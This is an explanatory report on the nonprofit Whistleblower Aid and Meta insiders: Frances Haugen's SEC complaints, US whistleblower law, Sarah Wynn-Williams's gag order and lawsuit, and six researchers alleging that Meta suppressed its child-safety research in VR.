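# Whistleblower Aid, its Meta clients and the push for legal protection of tech insiders

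## Whistleblower Aid and Frances Haugen's disclosures of 2021

Whistleblower Aid is a nonprofit law firm in Washington, D.C. that represents whistleblowers. John Tye, a former State Department official, and the attorney Mark Zaid founded it in 2017, at first mostly to represent federal employees and contractors. Its best-known client is Frances Haugen, a product manager who left Facebook in May 2021 with copies of tens of thousands of internal documents, which went to regulators, Congress and the press. (Facebook's parent company took the name Meta that October.) Federal law protected people who reported that a company had misled its shareholders, but not those who reported that a product hurt teenagers, so her lawyers argued that Facebook had misled its shareholders.

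### The firm

Tye had been a whistleblower himself. As head of the State Department's internet freedom section, he attended a classified briefing on the National Security Agency and learned that the agency was collecting Americans' data under an executive order that the press had overlooked. In *The Making of a Modern Whistleblower* (2021), he told Julia Angwin, editor of The Markup, that he then hired lawyers, met two inspectors general and the staff of both congressional intelligence committees, and published an article in The Washington Post after the government's prepublication review. The lawyers cost him about $13,000. Even though he had the money and knew whom to ask, he came away thinking that whistleblowers lacked good options.

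His firm sticks to the same lawful route. It tells people never to send it classified information and directs them to investigators with security clearances. Its early clients included Signe Swenson, a former fundraiser who came forward in the affair over Jeffrey Epstein and MIT, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *In Wake of MIT-Epstein News, 'Whistleblower Aid' Sees Uptick in Informants* (2019). Later in 2019, the firm ran a public appeal for the whistleblower who had reported President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president. Nonprofit Quarterly (2019) reported that the appeal raised more than $180,000. Libby Liu, a specialist in press and internet freedom, became chief executive in April 2021, and Haugen became a client shortly afterwards.

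Clients pay the firm only a small share of any award they receive from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that polices what public companies tell investors. Donations from foundations and the public have to cover the rest of its costs. The Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar, gave $150,000 in 2020. In 2024 the firm took in about $1.36 million and spent about $2.14 million.

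Roughly half of Whistleblower Aid's cases now come from tech, according to AIWI's *Whistleblower Aid*, an entry in a directory of support for AI whistleblowers. Besides Haugen, its tech clients include Joohn Choe, a Facebook contractor who alleged that the company broke US sanctions on pro-Russian rebels, and Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security. According to the same entry, clients may bring evidence of a threat to public safety, and the firm will consider a case without clear law-breaking if the public interest is large, but it turns away cases in which nobody suspects any law-breaking. That limit is sensible because the firm's lawyers rely mainly on protected disclosures, which are reports that the law shields because of their content, who receives them and who makes them.

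### What the law protected in 2021

No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general from retaliation, which means dismissal, demotion, threats or other harm for reporting. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal think tank LawAI, explains that protection comes from a patchwork of laws. One federal statute covers railway workers, and another covers workers in food plants. State laws fill some of the gaps. California, Facebook's home state, protects employees who report a breach of any law to the government or inside the company. For an employee of a listed technology company, the most useful federal laws were two acts about fraud on investors.

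The older law is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which covers employees of companies with publicly registered securities. The employee must reasonably believe that the conduct amounts to mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or violates an SEC rule or another federal law on shareholder fraud. They must report it to a federal regulator or law enforcement agency, a member or committee of Congress, or a supervisor or someone else at the company with authority to investigate. If the employer retaliates, the employee has 180 days to complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary doesn't reach a final decision within another 180 days, the employee can sue in federal court and request a jury trial. An employee who wins is entitled to reinstatement, back pay with interest, and legal costs. The law's text, which the Labor Department reproduces in OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, also voids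 any contract that waives these rights or forces the dispute into arbitration, a private alternative to court.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 is more generous but harder to qualify for. It created the SEC's award programme, under which a whistleblower whose original information leads to a successful enforcement action receives between 10 and 30 percent of what the agency recovers. Whistleblowers who suffer retaliation can sue in federal court for double back pay, as the SEC's *Whistleblower Protections* sets out. To qualify, they must have reported to the SEC in writing. Digital Realty Trust fired Paul Somers, a vice president, after he told senior management about possible securities violations. He had not reported them to the SEC, and he had not filed a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint in time. In February 2018 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against him, holding that Dodd-Frank's protection against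 retaliation does not extend to people who have not reported to the SEC, according to SCOTUSblog's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*.

An SEC rule also bars anyone from taking action to stop a person from contacting the agency. This limits what a company can do with a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract in which a person promises to keep certain information secret. But Sarbanes-Oxley's list of recipients does not include the press, and telling a reporter does not meet Dodd-Frank's condition.

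Both acts also require the report to be about a violation, but a product can injure people without breaking securities or fraud law. If an engineer learns that a recommendation system steers 14-year-olds from healthy recipes to content promoting anorexia, and no statute forbids this, neither act covers a report of that fact alone. California's broader law has the same gap. LawAI gives the example of an AI company that releases a model despite tests showing it can give extremely effective help to someone building a bioweapon. Unless the release breaks some law, the California statute does not protect an employee who warns the government.

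But if the company has told investors that the product is safe and its own files show otherwise, the engineer may have a securities violation to report.

### From harm to users to a claim about investors

Haugen joined Facebook in 2019, led product work on civic misinformation and later moved to counter-espionage. A mutual colleague suggested that she call Tye, and they first spoke for about twenty minutes over the encrypted app Signal. His first advice was to file with the SEC. She hesitated, because she did not want an adversarial fight with the company. Tye gave her two reasons: filing would trigger the protections of Dodd-Frank and Sarbanes-Oxley, and the SEC was among the agencies most likely to bring a case. (Strictly, only Dodd-Frank required the filing. Sarbanes-Oxley would have covered a report to Congress too.)

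The firm filed eight complaints, each accusing Facebook of "material misrepresentations and omissions in statements to investors". A fact is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would care about it. The table draws on summaries of the filings by CBS News (*Whistleblower's SEC complaint*) and the legal site Just Security.

| Subject | Facebook's public position | Internal material in the complaint |
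|---|---|---|
| Teenagers' health | Mark Zuckerberg told Congress he did not believe the platform harms children | 13.5% of teen girls on Instagram said it worsened thoughts of suicide and self-injury; 17% said it worsened eating problems |
| 2020 election and 6 January | Facebook removes incitement and works against misinformation | Test accounts that followed mainstream conservative pages got conspiracy recommendations within two days |
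| Violence abroad | Facebook is taking the right corrective action after Myanmar | Without adequate Hindi and Bengali detection tools, much anti-Muslim content escaped notice |
| Famous users | The rules apply to everyone | Staff reviewed under 10% of content from accounts in the "XCheck" programme |
| News Feed ranking | The 2018 change puts friends and family first | Staff projected that dropping the new ranking model would cut misinformation by 30–50% |
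| Human trafficking | Facebook has policies and technology to prevent it | Investigators found recruitment, facilitation and exploitation on the platform |
| Audience size | Figures for users and advertising reach | Advertising models failed to account for people with several accounts |
| Hate speech | Facebook proactively removes over 90% of the hate speech it identifies | It removes as little as 3–5% of all hate speech |

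For the complaint about teenagers, the lawyers had to explain why shareholders should care. They argued that parents and teens who knew the truth would use the apps less, which would cut advertising revenue and returns; that some people would refuse on ethical grounds to own the shares; and that investors might fear tougher regulation. The argument holds in theory, but it makes a girl's eating disorder legally relevant because of its possible effect on the share price. Legal experts called the filings "creative", according to SEJ's *Whistleblower Alleges Facebook Misled Investors About Climate*, which excerpts The Washington Post's report on two further complaints the firm filed for Haugen in February 2022.

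Some of the complaints are stronger than others. The two percentages for hate speech can both be true, because one is a share of what Facebook had identified and the other is a share of all hate speech on the platform, including posts nobody caught. If Zuckerberg told Congress without qualification that Facebook removed some 94 percent of hate speech, as Just Security summarises the allegation, that complaint is stronger. His statement on children is harder to challenge because he spoke of what he believed. The figures behind that complaint also come from surveys of how girls thought Instagram affected them, which cannot by themselves prove that it did.

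The audience complaint has the clearest link to Facebook's finances, because advertising is nearly all of the company's revenue. That is probably why Senator Elizabeth Warren chose this subject when she asked the Justice Department and the SEC to investigate. Her letter of 9 December 2021, which does not mention teenagers, cited a Whistleblower Aid filing and evidence from an advertisers' lawsuit (Warren, 2021). In that evidence, a Facebook product manager described income from an inflated audience metric as "revenue we should have never made".

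Warren also quoted the main anti-fraud rule, whose wording limits the method. The rule bans false statements and the omission of facts whose absence makes a company's statements misleading. Tye had put it more broadly to 60 Minutes, the CBS programme, saying that a public company may not even withhold material information. Under the rule's text, however, silence alone is not a violation, so a whistleblower has much less basis for a complaint against a company that says very little about the safety of its products.

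### The hearing, the press and the bill

Haugen at first wanted to stay anonymous. Tye told her this was reasonable but would keep her from speaking publicly about policy, and she chose to speak publicly. She picked the reporter Jeff Horwitz of The Wall Street Journal, which began publishing its series on the documents in September 2021. She appeared on 60 Minutes on 3 October and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later. A consortium of other news outlets began publishing its own articles on 22 October. According to The Information, Whistleblower Aid managed the media rollout, helped redact the documents and organize the hearing, and flew her to Washington.

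The hearing transcript, *Protecting Kids Online* (U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, 2023), records sympathy from both parties. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, had sued tobacco companies as Connecticut's attorney general and compared Haugen's documents to the files that exposed what those companies knew. Haugen testified that 5 to 6 percent of 14-year-olds met Facebook's own strict test for "problematic use", which required them to admit both that they could not control their use and that it was harming their health or schoolwork. Her main request was for access to data. She argued that regulators who cannot see inside Facebook are like a transport department that regulates cars by watching them drive down the highway. She wanted independent researchers to have full access, and she doubted that adjustments to privacy law or to platforms' legal immunity would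 be enough without it.

By 9 October the firm had paid out "well over a quarter million dollars", Tye told The Markup. The money went on legal fees, security, media coaches, consultants, travel, computer hardware and a team to redact the files. The firm had also hired three outside law firms and a public relations company. Most charities can raise money for a project before they start it, but Tye could not mention this one until most of the work was over, so the firm spent hundreds of thousands of dollars before the public knew that a Facebook whistleblower existed. Whistleblower Aid then opened a crowdfunding page, *Support Frances Haugen, Facebook's Whistleblower*, and promised to use any surplus to help other whistleblowers.

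### Facebook's reply and the critics of the campaign

Facebook disputed the interpretation of the documents. An Instagram spokesperson told 60 Minutes that on 11 of 12 well-being issues, teenage girls who struggled with them said Instagram made things better. This is a fair point about the average girl, but it does not refute the complaint, because an app can help most troubled teenagers and still make suicidal thoughts worse for some. Guy Rosen, the vice president for integrity, wrote that the prevalence of hate speech had fallen by about half in three quarters, to 0.05 percent. Prevalence is the share of viewed content that is hate speech, which differs from the measures already discussed. Lena Pietsch, a policy spokeswoman, argued that if research had identified an exact solution to such problems, the industry and governments would have solved them long ago. Zuckerberg complained of a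 coordinated effort to paint a false picture through selective leaks.

Other critics focused on Haugen's funding. Politico reported on 20 October that Omidyar was backing her and that this gave her an edge many corporate whistleblowers lack, according to an excerpt in RealClearPolicy's *The Tech Billionaire Aiding the Facebook Whistleblower* (2021). Luminate, another of his philanthropic organisations, was handling her press and government relations in Europe, according to The Hill's *Ebay founder funding Facebook whistleblower*. In *Pierre Omidyar's Financing of the Facebook "Whistleblower" Campaign Reveals a Great Deal*, the journalist Glenn Greenwald described a sprawling publicity and legal network. He saw a campaign to end free discourse online, helped by news outlets that he said had long agitated for censorship.

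Luminate openly defended its role in a statement quoted in motoring.co.za's *Meet the tech billionaire and organisation behind Facebook whistle-blower Frances Haugen*, saying it wanted to support "a broad public debate" about the evidence. Omidyar's $150,000 arrived in 2020, before Haugen had called Tye, so it cannot have been a payment for her case. Her position on censorship was nearly the opposite of the one Greenwald feared. In written answers to senators, she opposed letting Facebook define good and bad content without substantial transparency and public oversight, and she preferred changes that would make the platform slower and centred on family and friends.

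Greenwald was right that this was a professional publicity operation partly backed by a billionaire, and readers in October 2021 had reason to want to know that. But it has little bearing on whether the internal studies were genuine. A whistleblowing researcher writing for the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) observes that insiders who successfully raise the alarm often have allies who amplify their message and help protect them. On that view, Haugen's backing was unusual mainly in its size.

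### What came of it

It is not publicly known whether the SEC ever acted on the complaints. The agency told 60 Minutes that it does not comment on whether an investigation exists. Dodd-Frank requires it to review what a whistleblower submits, but the agency decides whether to investigate and how long to take. State attorneys general moved faster. In November 2021, Ohio's attorney general sued Meta on behalf of investors for more than $100 billion, using much the same theory as the complaints, and a bipartisan group of state attorneys general opened a consumer protection investigation. But the disclosures may also have made Meta more restrictive internally. In 2025, current and former employees alleged that the company had tightened its control over research after Haugen came forward.

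Tye told the German broadcaster DW in November 2021 that once the disclosures are out, "it is the job of other people" to secure accountability, and that new laws take time. DW judged that most disclosures by earlier tech whistleblowers had faded without real legal impact.

Facebook had taken no legal action against Haugen by 9 October 2021, according to The Markup, but her legal position was less secure than her lawyers' public statements implied. Andrew Bakaj, one of her lawyers, stressed that her disclosures to the SEC and Congress were lawful and protected, but lawyers outside the case thought Facebook could sue for breach of contract if she had signed an NDA, according to Tech News Day's *Experts*. Tye told 60 Minutes that Dodd-Frank protected her from lawsuits. He was more careful with Angwin days later, saying that Haugen's confidentiality agreement explicitly allowed her to talk to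 the SEC and Congress, but that even a frivolous suit could be "very costly and devastating". His answer did not address her disclosures to The Wall Street Journal. Angwin also asked whether laws against workplace retaliation protect someone who has already left. Tye expected courts to say yes because they had read other statutes that way, but he had no ruling on Dodd-Frank or Sarbanes-Oxley to cite.

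Haugen described the gaps herself in a written reply to Senator John Thune, who had asked what Congress could fix. If she had driven a bus or worked in a hospital, she wrote, the break room would have displayed a phone number to call about dangers to the public. At Facebook she knew of nobody independent she could tell, and she doubted that employees would trust an internal channel if one existed. She was grateful for Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank but worried that former employees like her had not heard of them, and that staff of private companies seemed to have no equivalent. She was right about private companies under Sarbanes-Oxley, but Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower by the reporting of a securities violation, whether or not the company is listed. She asked Congress "at a minimum" to extend the existing protections to private companies. She also wanted training for employers and staff,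 and reward programmes.

Haugen's comparison with bus drivers implies broader protection than her minimum proposal, extending Sarbanes-Oxley to private companies. The phone number in the drivers' break room is for anyone who sees a danger, whether or not it breaks a law, and some federal safety statutes protect workers who report such hazards. Extending Sarbanes-Oxley would keep the requirement that a report concern a legal violation. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a May 2025 bill, would relax that requirement for people who report dangers from AI.

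## Sarah Wynn-Williams and the order not to criticise Meta

Lawyers outside Haugen's case thought Facebook could sue her for breach of contract. Meta has since brought that kind of claim against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former New Zealand diplomat who worked on Facebook's global public policy from 2011 until the company fired her in 2017. Her memoir of those years, *Careless People*, came out in the United States on 11 March 2025. The next day an arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting it and stop criticising Meta.

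Wynn-Williams's *Complaint* (2026), which opened her own case against Meta, lists Selendy Gay and Katz Banks Kumin as her counsel, not Whistleblower Aid. It covers her report to the SEC and her Senate testimony without naming any lawyers who helped with them, so a role for Whistleblower Aid at those stages is possible but unproven. Her case shows what a company can do when an insider who has signed a promise of silence speaks to the public.

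### What she alleged about China

Wynn-Williams agreed in April 2024 to report to the SEC and, according to the broadcaster KQED, filed her 78-page report in early March 2025. In it she alleged that Facebook, while trying to enter the Chinese market, gave the Chinese government access to user data, removed accounts based in the United States at that government's request, and gave Congress false testimony at least three times. She also sent a complaint to the Justice Department in March 2025. On 9 April she told a Senate subcommittee that Meta had worked with the Chinese Communist Party to silence the party's critics on its platforms.

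Wynn-Williams had some direct knowledge because she temporarily oversaw China policy from January 2017. Her lawsuit quotes an internal document which warned that Facebook employees would be responsible for "user data responses that could lead to death, torture and incarceration". The lawsuit also describes how Facebook blocked Guo Wengui, a Chinese billionaire who had sought asylum in the United States. Chinese officials had allegedly told Facebook that its handling of Guo would affect whether the company could enter China.

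The quoted warning is about what would happen if the plan went ahead. It is good evidence that Facebook knew the risks and kept planning, but weaker evidence that the company ever handed over the data.

Her lawyers are wrong to write that Meta "does not and cannot deny" her disclosures, since they quote a Meta spokesperson, Andy Stone, calling the book "a mix of old claims and false accusations about our executives". He also said that Facebook had fired her for poor performance and "toxic behavior". His denials are general, however, and do not explain the document or the treatment of Guo.

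### From the severance agreement to the order

Facebook fired Wynn-Williams on 24 August 2017, and she signed a severance agreement two weeks later. Meta has argued that her payout was $780,000, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. She says she had to sign to keep her family's health cover and to claim back more than $300,000 in work expenses, including Mark Zuckerberg's hotel rooms.

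The agreement contains a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company even truthfully. It covers "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about Facebook, its staff, its products or Wynn-Williams's departure. In return, Facebook promised not to issue disparaging statements about her. A separate clause sends disputes over the agreement to arbitration.

Her publisher, Macmillan, announced the book on 5 March 2025. Meta's lawyers wrote to Macmillan the next day about possible defamation, but on 7 March they filed for emergency arbitration instead. Wynn-Williams did not attend the hearing on 11 March. She alleges that Meta sent notice only to a defunct email address from its old employment records, but sent the resulting order to a working one.

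The emergency arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, ruled on 12 March. He found that Meta would suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" without emergency relief, Insurance Journal (2025) reported, and that it was likely to win its contract claim. He had no power over Macmillan, which had not signed the agreement, so the book stayed on sale. But he ordered Wynn-Williams:

- not to make disparaging, critical or detrimental comments about Meta, except as Sections 4 and 9 of the severance agreement permit
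- not to promote the book, on a tour or otherwise
- not to publish or distribute it further, as far as she controls this
- not to repeat or amplify her earlier criticism in any forum
- to retract that criticism wherever it appears, again as far as she controls this.

The order applies "regardless of whether Ms. Wynn-Williams believes her statements are true or false" because Meta brought a contract claim, not a libel claim. Meta would lose a libel case over any statement that was true, but the arbitrator in a contract case decides whether she made critical comments after promising not to, even if they were accurate. Stone was therefore wrong to post that the ruling "affirms" that a "false and defamatory book should never have been published". According to Wynn-Williams's lawsuit, Gowen made no findings about the book's content.

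Meta is claiming $50,000 for each breach of the clause, so sixteen breaches would cost her more than the whole payout. It also wants compensatory and punitive damages, and her proceeds from any book sales it can attribute to the breaches.

### Whether she can still talk to Congress and regulators

The exception in the order offers a whistleblower little clear protection. Section 9 allows good-faith opinions in the course of later work, but only if they are not disparaging. Wynn-Williams's lawsuit quotes one sentence of Section 4, in which she gives up any "monetary benefit" from claims that government agencies bring on her behalf, but that sentence does not stop her from helping an agency. She can also rely on the SEC's rule against obstructing reports to it.

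She argues that the same sentence unlawfully deprives her of an SEC award. Meta could reply that the SEC brings cases for the public, not on her behalf, but on that reading the sentence would not stop her from collecting an award.

She is less clearly free to speak to legislators. Her lawyers wrote in a filing, described in a CNN story carried by KRDO, that members of the US Congress, the British Parliament and the European Parliament had asked to speak to her about the book and that the order was preventing her from responding. On 31 March, Gowen refused to lift the order. He suggested that it ruled out "informal discussions with legislators in the United States and Europe", because they or their aides might promote the book by "parroting" it.

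Wynn-Williams testified to the Senate nine days later. Meta declined to tell a reporter whether it would seek sanctions over her testimony, and the sanctions requests described in her lawsuit concern public events. So in practice she has been able to testify formally. But the limit on informal contact is serious, because legislators often need to talk to a potential witness before deciding whether to call her.

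Five days after the hearing, Senator Chuck Grassley (2025) wrote to Zuckerberg that Meta's employees must be able to make protected disclosures "without illegal restrictions and bullying". He asked for answers by 28 April about the company's severance, non-disparagement and other employment agreements.

### The lawsuit of June 2026

The parties paused the arbitration for mediation in 2025, but by March 2026 they had resumed it before a new arbitrator, who was to decide the full case. He declined to lift or clarify the order. On 25 June Wynn-Williams sued in federal court in California to cancel the order and stop the arbitration. Her lawyers at Selendy Gay announced the suit in *Meta Sued Over Surveillance and Gag Order Silencing Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2026).

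Wynn-Williams argues that the order is an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before anyone has decided whether the speech is unlawful. The First Amendment restricts the government, and Meta and the arbitrator are private, so her *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) relies on the principle that a court may cancel an arbitrator's order that grants relief no court could grant.

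Wynn-Williams agreed not to disparage Meta and took money for it, but her best argument is that the order goes further than her promise. The contract covers disparaging comments, while the order also bans "promoting" the book, without defining the word. In April 2026 the new arbitrator said she had probably violated the order if she chose to appear somewhere and should have known that her presence would encourage sales. Under that reading, she could violate the order by appearing at a book festival, which her promise not to disparage Meta does not forbid.

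Another argument rests on the federal Ending Forced Arbitration Act, which lets a person alleging sexual harassment reject an arbitration agreement made before the dispute in a case that relates to it. Wynn-Williams alleges that Joel Kaplan, her supervisor, sexually harassed her for years, and that Facebook fired her while she was gathering evidence for its investigators. Facebook's investigation had cleared him a month earlier, and its employment lawyer later called his conduct "above reproach".

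The court would have to resolve two disputed points in her favour. First, she signed the agreement after the alleged harassment and her dismissal, so Meta can argue that the dispute already existed. Second, Meta's claim is about a book that covers China, Myanmar and advertising to teenagers as well as the alleged harassment. Sarbanes-Oxley's ban on forced arbitration does not obviously help her either, because it concerns a worker's own claim of retaliation under that law, and Meta brought this one.

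She has several further arguments against the contract itself:

| Argument | Basis | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Meta promised not to enforce such terms | In 2018 it announced an end to forced arbitration of harassment claims; in 2022 it told shareholders that its employment agreements did not stop staff discussing workplace conduct | Neither statement expressly released former employees from severance agreements |
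| Duress | She needed health cover after life-threatening complications in childbirth | She received a large payout and did not go to court until 2026 |
| Facebook broke the agreement first | It refused to repay $310,953 in approved expenses | The court must decide whether this was serious enough to free her from her own promises |
| The clause violates federal labour law | The National Labor Relations Board ruled against Meta over similar language in 2024 | That law excludes supervisors, and she was a director, though she says she had no independent power to hire or fire |
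| The clause violates California's Silenced No More Act | The act voids separation terms that forbid disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace | It took effect in 2022, more than four years after she signed |

Much of Wynn-Williams's case concerns harassment and working conditions. Her lawyers have had to choose how to frame it, much as Haugen's lawyers did when they presented harm to teenagers as a fraud on investors. If Wynn-Williams wins because of how Facebook treated her at work, she may also regain the freedom to talk about China, but her win would do little for a colleague who knew the same facts and had never been harassed. Her suit also makes no retaliation claim under Dodd-Frank or Sarbanes-Oxley, perhaps partly because she had left Facebook years before she went to the SEC.

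### The surveillance allegation and the wait for a ruling

Wynn-Williams accuses Meta of surveillance. Company representatives attended her public appearances across the United Kingdom, and one of Meta's lawyers took photographs that the company submitted as evidence. Meta asked the arbitrator to fine her $1,500 for each alleged violation of the order, partly because other people at these events had mentioned or held up her book. According to her lawsuit, Meta had no evidence that she herself had discussed the book or the company.

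At the Hay Festival in Wales on 31 May 2026, she sat on a panel about technology policy but did not speak. The organisers had agreed not to sell her book. Meta nevertheless asked for more sanctions. It argued that her fellow panellists were known critics of the company and that her silence had drawn attention to the book. It also wanted her to disclose her appearances in advance.

"Surveillance" is a strong word for attending public events, and a company that has won an order is entitled to check whether the other side obeys it. The request for her future schedule and the argument about Hay are harder to defend. Meta's reasoning about Hay implies that she could break an order against speaking by staying silent in public.

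Meta replied publicly that Wynn-Williams was using the legal process to sell books, and that an arbitrator had already ruled that the book broke the agreement (Fortune, 2026). This overstates the ruling, which was preliminary and found only that Meta was likely to win. In July, Senator Josh Hawley, whose subcommittee had heard Wynn-Williams's testimony, wrote to Zuckerberg to condemn what he called efforts to "destroy" her "with lawfare" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Demands Accountability from Meta for Retaliatory Lawfare Treatment of Whistleblower*, 2026). Neither his letter nor Grassley's has any legal force over the arbitration.

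At a court hearing in August, her lawyers asked the judge to throw out the order. Meta answered that she had agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she accepted the $780,000. She is challenging the agreement itself, so Meta's answer does not settle the matter, but the payment weakens her claim that she had no real choice.

The order was still in force when Wynn-Williams gave the Orwell Lecture in London on 26 November 2026, according to Political Quarterly's *The Modern Memory Hole*. The British journalist Emily Maitlis (2026), who described the lecture in *Emily Maitlis's diary*, mentions no ruling from the judge and no result from the full arbitration hearing, which had been due in October. Maitlis had recorded Wynn-Williams's only broadcast interview about the book in March 2025. Her allegations still reached the public, because *Careless People* became a number one bestseller, but the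 order has kept journalists from questioning her about them, which makes them harder to test.

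## The six Meta researchers of 2025 and the dismissal of two of them

In May 2025, six researchers, all clients of Whistleblower Aid, reported Meta to Congress. They alleged that company lawyers had blocked, edited and deleted research on dangers to users. Their main concern was children in virtual reality (VR), where people wear headsets and meet in simulated spaces. Unlike Wynn-Williams, who had left Facebook long before she spoke out, two of the six still worked at Meta when they reported it, and Meta dismissed both within about a year. One of the six has since testified against Meta in two state trials. As far as is publicly known, no court or agency has decided whether Meta suppressed the research or whether it dismissed the two men for reporting it.

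### The disclosure of May 2025

Jason Sattizahn, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, worked at Meta from 2018 to 2024, first on Facebook Marketplace and later on the safety of the company's VR headsets. Cayce Savage led research on how young people experienced VR. They appear in the disclosure as Alpha and Beta. Joshua DeFriez, who studied VR products, and William Sevedge, who worked on wearable devices, appear as Charlie and Delta. Both joined Meta in 2022 and still worked there when they came forward. The other two researchers, both former employees, have stayed anonymous.

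The six sent their disclosure to Congress on 14 May 2025, with sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents. In September, Whistleblower Aid (2025) announced that they had also filed it with the SEC and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the children's privacy law COPPA. In its release, the firm accused Meta's leaders of lying to shareholders as well as to the public and Congress, which kept open the securities route that Haugen's lawyers had used. The SEC filing could also protect the two current employees under Dodd-Frank.

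Whistleblower Aid represents DeFriez and Sevedge in their whistleblowing, including their work with congressional investigators. Katz Banks Kumin, a law firm that also represents Wynn-Williams, advises them on their employment and dismissal. Whistleblower Aid evidently helped prepare the testimony too, since the copy of Sattizahn's statement on the Senate's website still begins with a note to add the firm's logo.

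### Lawyers in the research process

In *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, Sattizahn (2025) wrote that Meta tightened its control of research after Haugen's disclosures in 2021. Researchers on sensitive subjects were each assigned a company lawyer, who had to approve their plans, data and reports at every stage. In his written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, he added that lawyers refused whole studies because having the data would be "risky" for Meta. With rare exceptions, he wrote, they edited the results of every report he published after 2021.

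His most specific example concerns a survey that found emotional and psychological harm among VR users, particularly women. A company lawyer told him to remove the questions about emotion and well-being from later surveys. He objected, and by his account she replied, "I know, this is ridiculous, but we have to do it."

Meta disputes that its lawyers could approve or reject projects, and says that they never edit results. Some legal review is reasonable, such as stopping a researcher from recording a child's name without a parent's consent. But privacy is a poor explanation for cutting a survey question about whether users felt distressed, so this example is more damaging to Meta than the fact that lawyers were involved.

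Evidence from Meta employees outside the group has since supported the wider allegation. At a federal trial in August 2026, Instagram's director of product design, Francesco Fogu, acknowledged that a figure showing that teenagers saw 1.5 times as much bullying, suicide, hate, nudity and violent content as adults had been removed from a 2023 presentation for Instagram's leaders, The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported. Fogu later said that the figure appeared on another slide. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, testified that the company had moved sensitive research on teenagers to a single team and reduced access to it after Haugen's leak, but he denied encouraging anyone to hide information. Lawyers also confronted him with messages about edits to a presentation on young people's well-being. The messages mentioned "litigation risk" and avoiding "more facebook files", according to Daily Journal's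 *Instagram chief pressed on efforts to limit 'exposure' to teen safety concerns* (2026).

This evidence concerns Instagram, not VR, and editing a slide is less serious than destroying a study. Still, the evidence makes it harder for Meta to dismiss the six as a few disgruntled VR researchers.

### Why a company might not want to know its users' ages

COPPA requires an online service to notify parents and get their verifiable consent before it collects personal information from a child under 13. This applies to services directed to children and to any other service with "actual knowledge" that it is collecting a child's data. Meta describes Facebook and Instagram as general-audience services. According to MLex, Meta argues that it cannot reliably count users under 13 because children lie about their ages, and says it removes those it identifies.

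A general-audience company can therefore avoid these duties if it never learns its users' ages, but not once it learns that a user is ten. A study that finds many children on a service may not amount to actual knowledge, because it may not identify any one of them. But the FTC's rule treats reliable evidence about a service's audience as relevant to whether the service is directed to children, so one good study could help bring the whole service under the law.

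The six say that Meta acted on this incentive. The best evidence is a 2023 message exchange, obtained by The Washington Post, in which a Meta lawyer advised a researcher to avoid collecting data that showed children using its VR devices, "due to regulatory concerns". As the Post described it, the advice covered any data showing that children were using the devices, which a researcher could gather without recording who they were. That is broader than the advice a careful lawyer might give to prevent researchers from gathering children's data unlawfully.

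According to Whistleblower Aid, one of the six told a manager that they felt uneasy about avoiding evidence of harm to children, and the manager told them to "swallow that ick". The restrictions also affected research on teenagers. A letter from senators to Meta, published by Senator Blackburn's office, quotes guidance not to ask teenagers questions that might lead them to discuss dieting or body image. Fear of COPPA cannot explain that guidance, because the law does not apply to teenagers.

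### The German interview

The most serious allegation of deletion concerns a family in western Germany, whom Meta's researchers visited in April 2023. The mother told them she did not let her sons interact with strangers in VR. Her teenage son then said that adults had repeatedly sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten. LeadingAge Ohio's *Employees Say Meta Suppressed Research on Child Safety* (2025) reprints this part of the Post's report, which relied on two of the researchers. Sattizahn says Meta ordered him to erase the evidence.

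Dani Lever, a Meta spokesperson, defended the deletion, saying that privacy rules require companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without verifiable parental consent. Sattizahn replied that the researchers had not interviewed the younger boy or recorded anything that could identify him, and that his mother had consented to the conversation.

He has the better argument on COPPA, because the law covers information that a service collects online from a child. Here, an older brother was talking to visitors at home. He is less convincing on the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, which covers information about any identifiable person, no matter who supplies it. A recording of the family could therefore fall under the GDPR. But the law does not cover anonymous information, so Meta could have deleted the recording and kept a note that strangers had propositioned a child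 under ten.

### Project Salsa

Meta lowered its minimum age for VR from 13 to 10 in a project that staff called Salsa because it was "spicy", meaning likely to attract regulators. It had already opened Horizon, its main VR app, to 13-to-17-year-olds. Sattizahn bases his account of Meta's motives on an internal overview, filed as one of DeFriez's exhibits. He says it presented the lower age as an "alternative" way to respond to FTC pressure over underage accounts. It also mentioned growth and retention, and included a complaint that popular apps were blocking Meta's users under 13.

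Sattizahn concludes that Meta redefined its underage users as permitted ones so it would have fewer to find and remove. The overview, as he describes it, supports that, but a more favourable reading is possible. COPPA lets companies serve young children if their parents consent, and Meta now has separate accounts for ages 10 to 12. If those children were already using headsets under false ages, moving them to such accounts could make them safer, though it would not help children under ten. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who chaired the hearing on the disclosure, wrote that internal documents put their share as high as 80 to 90 percent in some virtual rooms.

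### The hearing and Meta's reply

Sattizahn and Savage testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 9 September 2025, the day after the Post published its investigation. Sattizahn presented results from his research on VR users:

| Reported experience | All users | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any harm in the past three weeks | 44% | – | – |
| Rudeness | 39% | – | – |
| Physical sexual advances | 14% | – | – |
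| Verbal sexual advances | – | 23% | 9% |
| Anxiety or stress caused by harm | – | 47% | 23% |

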